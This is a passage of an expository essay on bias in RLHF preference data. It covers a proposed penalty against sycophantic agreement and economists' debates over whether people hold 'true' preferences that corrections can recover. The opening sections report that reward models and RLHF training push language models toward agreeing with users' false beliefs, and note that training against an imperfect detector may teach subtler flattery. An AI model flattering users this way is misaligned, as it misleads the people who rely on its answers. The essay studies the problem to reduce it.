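This amounts to comparing the mean rewards when λ is large, but the highest-scoring answers dominate when λ is small. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 90% of correcting answers score 0 and the other 10% score 3. Agreeing answers have the higher mean, 1 against 0.3. If half the answers agree at first, training with λ = 2 raises this share to 55%, but training with λ = 0.5 lowers it to 15%, because the system learns to give the few high-scoring corrections. The reverse can happen if a few flattering answers score extremely well. Developers who check only the mean rewards, or who test only light training, may therefore wrongly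 predict whether training will increase or decrease agreement.

If the starting model almost never agrees with mistakes, weak optimisation increases its agreement rate only slightly. With λ = 1, a reward gap of 0.5 raises the rate from 50% to 62%, but from 1% to only 1.6%.

Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. Agreeing answers had the higher mean reward on a similar share of prompts for all three (the 30 to 40% mentioned earlier). This share was slightly higher when the user challenged an answer with "Are you sure?" than when the user suggested a wrong answer. A language model trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic than the version it started from. The researchers produced the agreeing and correcting answers by giving a model different instructions, so part of the difference in reward may reflect tone rather than agreement.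 Their reward models are also small compared with those that leading developers use.

### A penalty for agreeing with mistakes

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief:

penalty = λ × ln(M(agreeing) / M(correcting))

If this is negative, the penalty is zero. They prove that this penalty changes the result of standard RLHF less than any other way of keeping training from increasing sycophancy on a prompt. If every agreeing answer scores 0.5 more than every correcting one, the penalty is 0.5. In the example with a few excellent corrections, it is 0.40 when λ = 2 and zero when λ = 0.5. A penalty measured at one level of optimisation pressure can therefore be wrong at another.

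The penalty only returns agreement to its level in the starting model, so it doesn't remove sycophancy that was already there. It also requires a detector that can recognise agreement, including agreement implied by which points an answer mentions. Someone also has to know which beliefs are false. Training against an imperfect detector may teach the system to flatter people in ways the detector misses.

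Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with their penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and found less sycophancy when they selected the highest-scoring of several answers. Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. They leave open whether the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one. A penalty's side effects are worth measuring directly, because the length penalty that Lamparth and colleagues tested made answers shorter but also more confident and less accurate.

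## Whether there is a true preference to recover

Every correction so far assumes that people have a preference which their biased choices fail to show. In the arithmetic example, the raters valued the short answer 1 unit more, but length bias added 1.5 units to the longer, wrong answer. Horter and colleagues state outright that people hold true preferences, which bias can obscure. But if people have no settled preference on a question, correcting their answer just replaces it with the developers' own.

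### When people take a choice back

The assumption is hard to doubt for many judgments. The raters who fell for the robot's fake grasp would surely have chosen differently if they had seen the hand from the side. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise the assumption in general but accept it for household energy. Competing suppliers sell the same product under complicated tariffs, and customers often don't choose the cheapest. Nobody wants to pay more for the same electricity, so it is reasonable to call this a mistake.

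People sometimes disown a choice even when no outside fact shows it to be wrong. The best-known case is the Allais paradox, which can be shown using a lottery with 100 tickets and four gambles that pay as follows.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

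Many people choose gamble 1, which is certain, over gamble 2. Many also choose 4 over 3, because a 10% chance of the larger prize seems better than an 11% chance of the smaller one. But within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble you pick. On tickets 1 to 11, gamble 1 pays the same as 3, and 2 pays the same as 4. The "sure-thing principle", part of the standard theory of rational choice, therefore implies that anyone who prefers 1 to 2 should prefer 3 to 4.

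The statistician Leonard Savage, who had made this principle an axiom of his theory, first chose gambles 1 and 4 himself. He then laid the gambles out by ticket, switched from 4 to 3, and wrote that he seemed to have corrected an error.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, looked for the same reaction in the laboratory. They asked people which rules they wanted their choices to follow, had them choose between lotteries, and then showed them any conflicts between the two. Most people (83%) wanted to follow the sure-thing principle, but three quarters of them broke it. When shown the conflict, 34% of those who had broken it changed their choices, 16% gave up the rule, and the other half did neither.

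In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell base their target for AI training on this kind of second thought. In their account, an aligned system gives the answer a person would give at *reflective equilibrium*, that is, if the person had their biases pointed out, all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. Philosophers usually use the term for the result of comparing general principles with judgments about particular cases and revising whichever seems less secure until the two fit, a process Savage went through on a small scale.

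Under this definition, a correction is right if the people being corrected would endorse it after reflection, not if an expert thinks it is good for them. But Irving and Askell are unsure that reflective equilibrium is well defined for humans, and they expect people to keep disagreeing however much they reflect. In those cases, they want a system to choose something reasonable on every view or return the question to people for more deliberation.

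### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues doubt that reflection always leads to an answer. They criticise *preference purification*, the practice of treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstructing what the person would have chosen without them. They argue that this practice treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, so that removing the faults would reveal the agent's own preferences. Nobody has explained how this inner agent thinks or where its preferences come from.

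Two experiments illustrate the difficulty. In one, students who had just been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Both groups faced the same decision about what to take home. Their valuations probably differed because losing a mug feels worse than not getting one, but that doesn't tell us whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. In the other experiment, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungry, than just after lunch. The time of day when they chose is a poor reason to want a different snack next week, but that doesn't tell us whether they should get an apple or a Mars bar.

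Infante and colleagues then imagine SuperReasoner, who is like an ordinary man called Joe except that he has unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. Joe takes whichever of cake and fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently. SuperReasoner knows precisely how each would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it, but these facts may not determine which is better overall. If they don't, and he feels the same pull as Joe towards the more prominent item, he makes no error of reasoning by giving in to it. If we insisted that a rational person must always have a fixed ranking, SuperReasoner would have to invent one, and we would learn nothing about Joe from it.

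They also argue that a model can describe people's choices well without describing the reasoning behind them, so removing a term from the model need not remove an error from anyone's reasoning. For example, some economists fit a model in which people overweight certain probabilities, then remove the overweighting to find the "real" preferences. People who choose gambles 1 and 4 behave as if they had the probabilities wrong, but the experimenter has just told them the probabilities, and they would repeat them correctly if asked.

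The 1.5 units for length are a term of this sort. This hardly matters when the raters are judging a sum with the wrong answer, because the answer is wrong however they reached their verdict. It matters much more when they are choosing between a short letter of condolence and a long one.

### Preferences made up on the spot

Some preferences may not exist until somebody asks about them. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products with an average retail price of about $70. Students first said whether they would buy each product at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay for it. Either answer could lead to a real purchase, so the students had a reason to answer honestly. The table gives the average maximum price for four of the products, with the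 students divided into fifths by those two digits.

| Product | Lowest fifth | Middle fifth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $13.45 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $29.27 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $12.55 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $18.09 | $37.55 |

The digits had a large effect on what students would pay, yet more than 95% of them valued the keyboard above the trackball, and nearly all valued the rare wine above the average one. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with only a range of acceptable prices. A student might be willing to pay anywhere from $5 to $30 for the average wine and from $10 to $50 for the rare one. If the student's digits are 25 and they happen to agree to pay $25 for the average wine, they will then value the rare one at more than $25, because they keep later answers consistent with the arbitrary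 first one.

Anchoring also affected the prices people set for something they had just experienced, so unfamiliarity with the goods doesn't fully explain it. In a second experiment, 132 people listened to 30 seconds of an unpleasant high-pitched tone. Some first considered whether they would listen again if paid 10 cents, some considered 50 cents, and some saw no figure. They then said, nine times, how much they would want to be paid to hear tones of different lengths. The average was 40 cents after the low figure, 60 cents after the high one and 44 cents with no figure. Ariely and colleagues report that the effect did not fade with experience. Later attempts to repeat such findings have had mixed results, and in at least one experiment a random number made no difference, though anchoring in general seems robust.

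*Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, a follow-up by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, reports an extreme case in which people sometimes can't tell whether an experience is good or bad even after trying a sample of it. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) say most researchers hold a middle view, that people construct preferences when they are new to something.

These results weaken one defence of preference data, that raters are consistent, because their consistency may come from remembering their first few answers. RLHF's reliance on comparisons is somewhat reassuring, since comparisons between similar products were stable in the results. But the rate at which people traded one kind of thing for another, such as money for noise, shifted. Raters make similar trade-offs when they weigh detail against brevity or honesty against kindness, and their rate may depend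 on which examples they happened to see first.

### People who keep the choice after hearing the argument

If an inconsistent choice is a mistake, people should drop it once they understand why. In 1974, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people gambles like Allais's, showed them an argument against whatever they had chosen, and let them choose again. The most common pattern of choices still broke the sure-thing principle.

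Their sample was small and the prizes were imaginary, but the result has held up with 147 people playing for real money. Of the 60 people who broke the principle at first, 32 (53%) switched to following it after reading Savage's argument for it. Of the 87 who had followed it, 31 (36%) read Allais's argument for breaking it and switched to the pattern he defended. The total number of rule-breakers barely changed, from 60 to 61. If the experimenter had presented only one side, people would have appeared to be correcting their errors if that side was Savage's, or reconsidering a rigid rule if it was Allais's.

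In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design made the standard rules look too attractive, partly because it listed them beside silly ones. They left out the silly rules, used more neutral wording and let people revisit all their choices, not only the ones that broke a rule. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person fixed it and ended up endorsing the rule, and as intentional if the person kept the choice and ended up rejecting the rule. Of the violations that fit either definition, about 70% were intentional.

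Even a choice that looks plainly worse can have a reason behind it. Herweg and colleagues use a pair of gambles that each offer a 20% chance of €30. The first also offers a 42% chance of €9, and the second only 38%. The same random draw decides both. On a fifth of the draws, the first pays nothing when the second would have paid €30, so someone who would hate to miss the €30 that way may prefer the second. In an earlier experiment with smaller prizes, 42% of people chose the second. The rule that people should pick the gamble with the better odds was also the only kind for which Herweg and colleagues did not find significantly more intentional violations than mistakes.

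People can keep a choice without endorsing it, though. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data and ran a new experiment with 451 people. They found that people treat violations as mistakes for only two of the rules. One is transitivity: if you prefer A to B and B to C, you should prefer A to C. The other is that adding a third option shouldn't change your ranking of the first two. They suggest that the remaining rules may be too complex for people to notice that they have broken them, even when prompted.

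The evidence therefore depends a good deal on the rule and on how the experimenter explains it. Almost all of it comes from lotteries, so the percentages may differ for judgments of AI answers.

### Correcting less than everything

Several researchers have looked for ways to use people's choices without assuming a complete set of hidden preferences. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed one in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). Roughly, they count one option as better for a person only if the person never picks the other when both are available, however the choice is framed. If the person's choices conflict, they leave the options unranked. They also set aside choices when separate evidence suggests a mistake, such as misunderstanding the options.

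Suppose one person values the mug at $7.12 when selling and $3.12 when choosing. The mug is then better than $3 and worse than $8, but it is unranked against amounts between the two valuations. If we learned that this person had named a high selling price because they expected to haggle, we could discard that price and narrow the unranked range. A reward model built this way would leave many pairs of answers unranked, which is awkward for training but may be accurate.

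In earlier work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel described a "cold" mode that plans ahead and a "hot" mode that responds automatically to cues. Infante and colleagues think such models are perhaps reasonable for drug users who keep trying and failing to quit, but are more sceptical of using them for everyday inconsistencies.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) applies a similar division to online platforms. In its model, users have an impulsive side that keeps scrolling and a reflective side that cares whether the time was well spent. A platform run solely for its users' benefit will still make mistakes if it measures that benefit by engagement, because some changes raise both while others raise engagement and make users worse off. The model assumes that the platform should serve the reflective side. Many users would agree, especially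 those who regret how they spent their evenings, but this support for the assumption comes from users' own judgment rather than the engagement data.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purifying preferences by distinguishing *procedural* rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from *structural* rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. On the structural account, purification doesn't require an inner agent who reasons perfectly. This answers the complaint about psychology, but it doesn't determine which preferences to choose when two coherent sets fit a person equally well.

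Infante and colleagues offer a more modest option, which they call regularisation. An economist mapping unemployment has to give every job seeker one home address, although some have two and some have none. The economist picks one by some rule, without claiming that it is where the person "really" lives. Developers could likewise treat a corrected reward function as a tidy approximation that a training algorithm can use.

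A more radical proposal is to stop treating preferences as the target. Zhi-Xuan and three colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social roles, such as assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. We already judge doctors and accountants partly by such standards. The proposal doesn't remove bias, because the people negotiating have biases too.

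### Questions of fact and questions of value

How much this should worry a developer depends on the question raters are asked. Whether the last line of a calculation is right doesn't depend on anyone's tastes, so a rater who gets it wrong has made an error. Horter and colleagues used questions of this kind in their tests. The tests are good evidence that a correction can recover right answers, but they can't show that it recovers preferences where no answer is right independently of what people think.

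Most judgments mix factual beliefs with preferences. A patient comparing two treatment plans relies on beliefs about survival rates and on how many months of discomfort they would accept for a better chance of survival. Developers can check the beliefs against medical records, but to call the trade-off biased, they need a view about how much comfort ought to count. Some researchers asked clinicians about accuracy and overall preference separately, which makes it easier to see which part of a judgment a correction changes.

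The same issue arises when a person's choices change over time. The person who set out for a restaurant and stopped for a snack seemed to want the meal, because the model treated impatience as a flaw in planning. But one could also say that the person knew best how hungry they were once they reached the snack bar. We can't tell from behaviour which reading is right, for the reasons that the impossibility results make precise. To choose one, we have to decide whether what the person wanted earlier or later should take priority.

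Such decisions aren't always controversial. Most people would rather not mark an essay down because of the writer's surname, and many who do it would be ashamed to learn of it. A developer who corrects for this bias is still making a value judgment, but it is easy to defend. It is harder to say who is entitled to decide whether a taste for warmth, confidence or long answers should also be corrected.

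### The charge of paternalism

A parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate is overriding what the child wants, not correcting a mistake, since chocolate really is pleasant. Infante and colleagues use this case to show that, in arguments about policy, calling an adult's choice a mistake makes changing it look like help rather than treating the adult as a child. In AI training, calling a person's judgement a "bias" can likewise make overriding it look like help.

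One reply is that influence is unavoidable. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who made the case for "nudges", give the example of a cafeteria director who has to put some food at the front of the counter. Whatever goes there will sell better, so the director can't just defer to what customers want. Developers using RLHF are in a similar position, since not correcting for length also assumes something about what people value. But the director can still put up a sign explaining the arrangement, and developers can likewise tell users what they have corrected for and let them switch the corrections off.

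Thaler and Sunstein also say they want to make people better off by their own standards. This is a good reply when people have a settled view that their choices don't reflect. But it gives no guidance for someone like Joe, whose preference between cake and fruit depends entirely on where they are on the counter.

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch accept much of the case that people choose badly, but they distinguish persuading people, which leaves them in control of their own evaluations, from exploiting flaws in how they decide. By that standard, an assistant that explains why it thinks a request is a mistake is easier to justify than one trained to do something else without saying so. Sugden adds that people who know their choices depend on context may still want others to respect those choices.

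It also matters whose judgment is being corrected. A developer who overrules a paid rater on whether a sum is correct takes nothing away from the rater, whose job was to help find the right answer. Overruling users about how they want their own letters to sound does take something away from them. A single reward model may make both kinds of correction, and a correction that a few developers choose can affect millions of users who never hear about it.

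### Tests a correction could face

The cleanest test of a correction uses questions with known answers. Developers can estimate a bias on one set of these questions and check whether correcting for it improves accuracy on another set, preferably about a different subject. If the correction fails this test, developers have little reason to trust it on harder questions. Passing shows that it can fix errors of fact.

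Where there is no right answer, developers could check whether users regret the results. They might randomly give half of a group of users the corrected system and the other half the ordinary one, then ask everyone some weeks later whether they would have wanted something different. The comparison is necessary because users would regret some results with either system.

Regret is an imperfect guide, however. Someone who received bad advice and never found out won't regret it. Infante and colleagues also point out that people's reports of their happiness depend on what they are attending to at the time, so a later answer can be as sensitive to context as the original choice. If people who want an apple after lunch want a Mars bar by late afternoon, which system scores better could depend on the hour of the survey. Asking at several times would at least reveal this.

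The remaining test, based on Irving and Askell's definition, is to show people their original choice, the corrected version and the reasons for the change, then ask which version they stand by. As in the lottery experiments, the result may depend on which argument people hear. The test therefore needs to present a fair argument for each side, check that people have understood both, and let them also revise choices that the developers did not want to change.

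Varying the order of the arguments would also help. If people settle on the same answer in either order, that is fairly good evidence of a preference worth recovering, even if they had to reflect to find it. If they side with whichever argument came last, they probably have no settled preference on the question. Asking more raters won't produce one, and letting each user choose would be more honest than training the system on a "corrected" answer.
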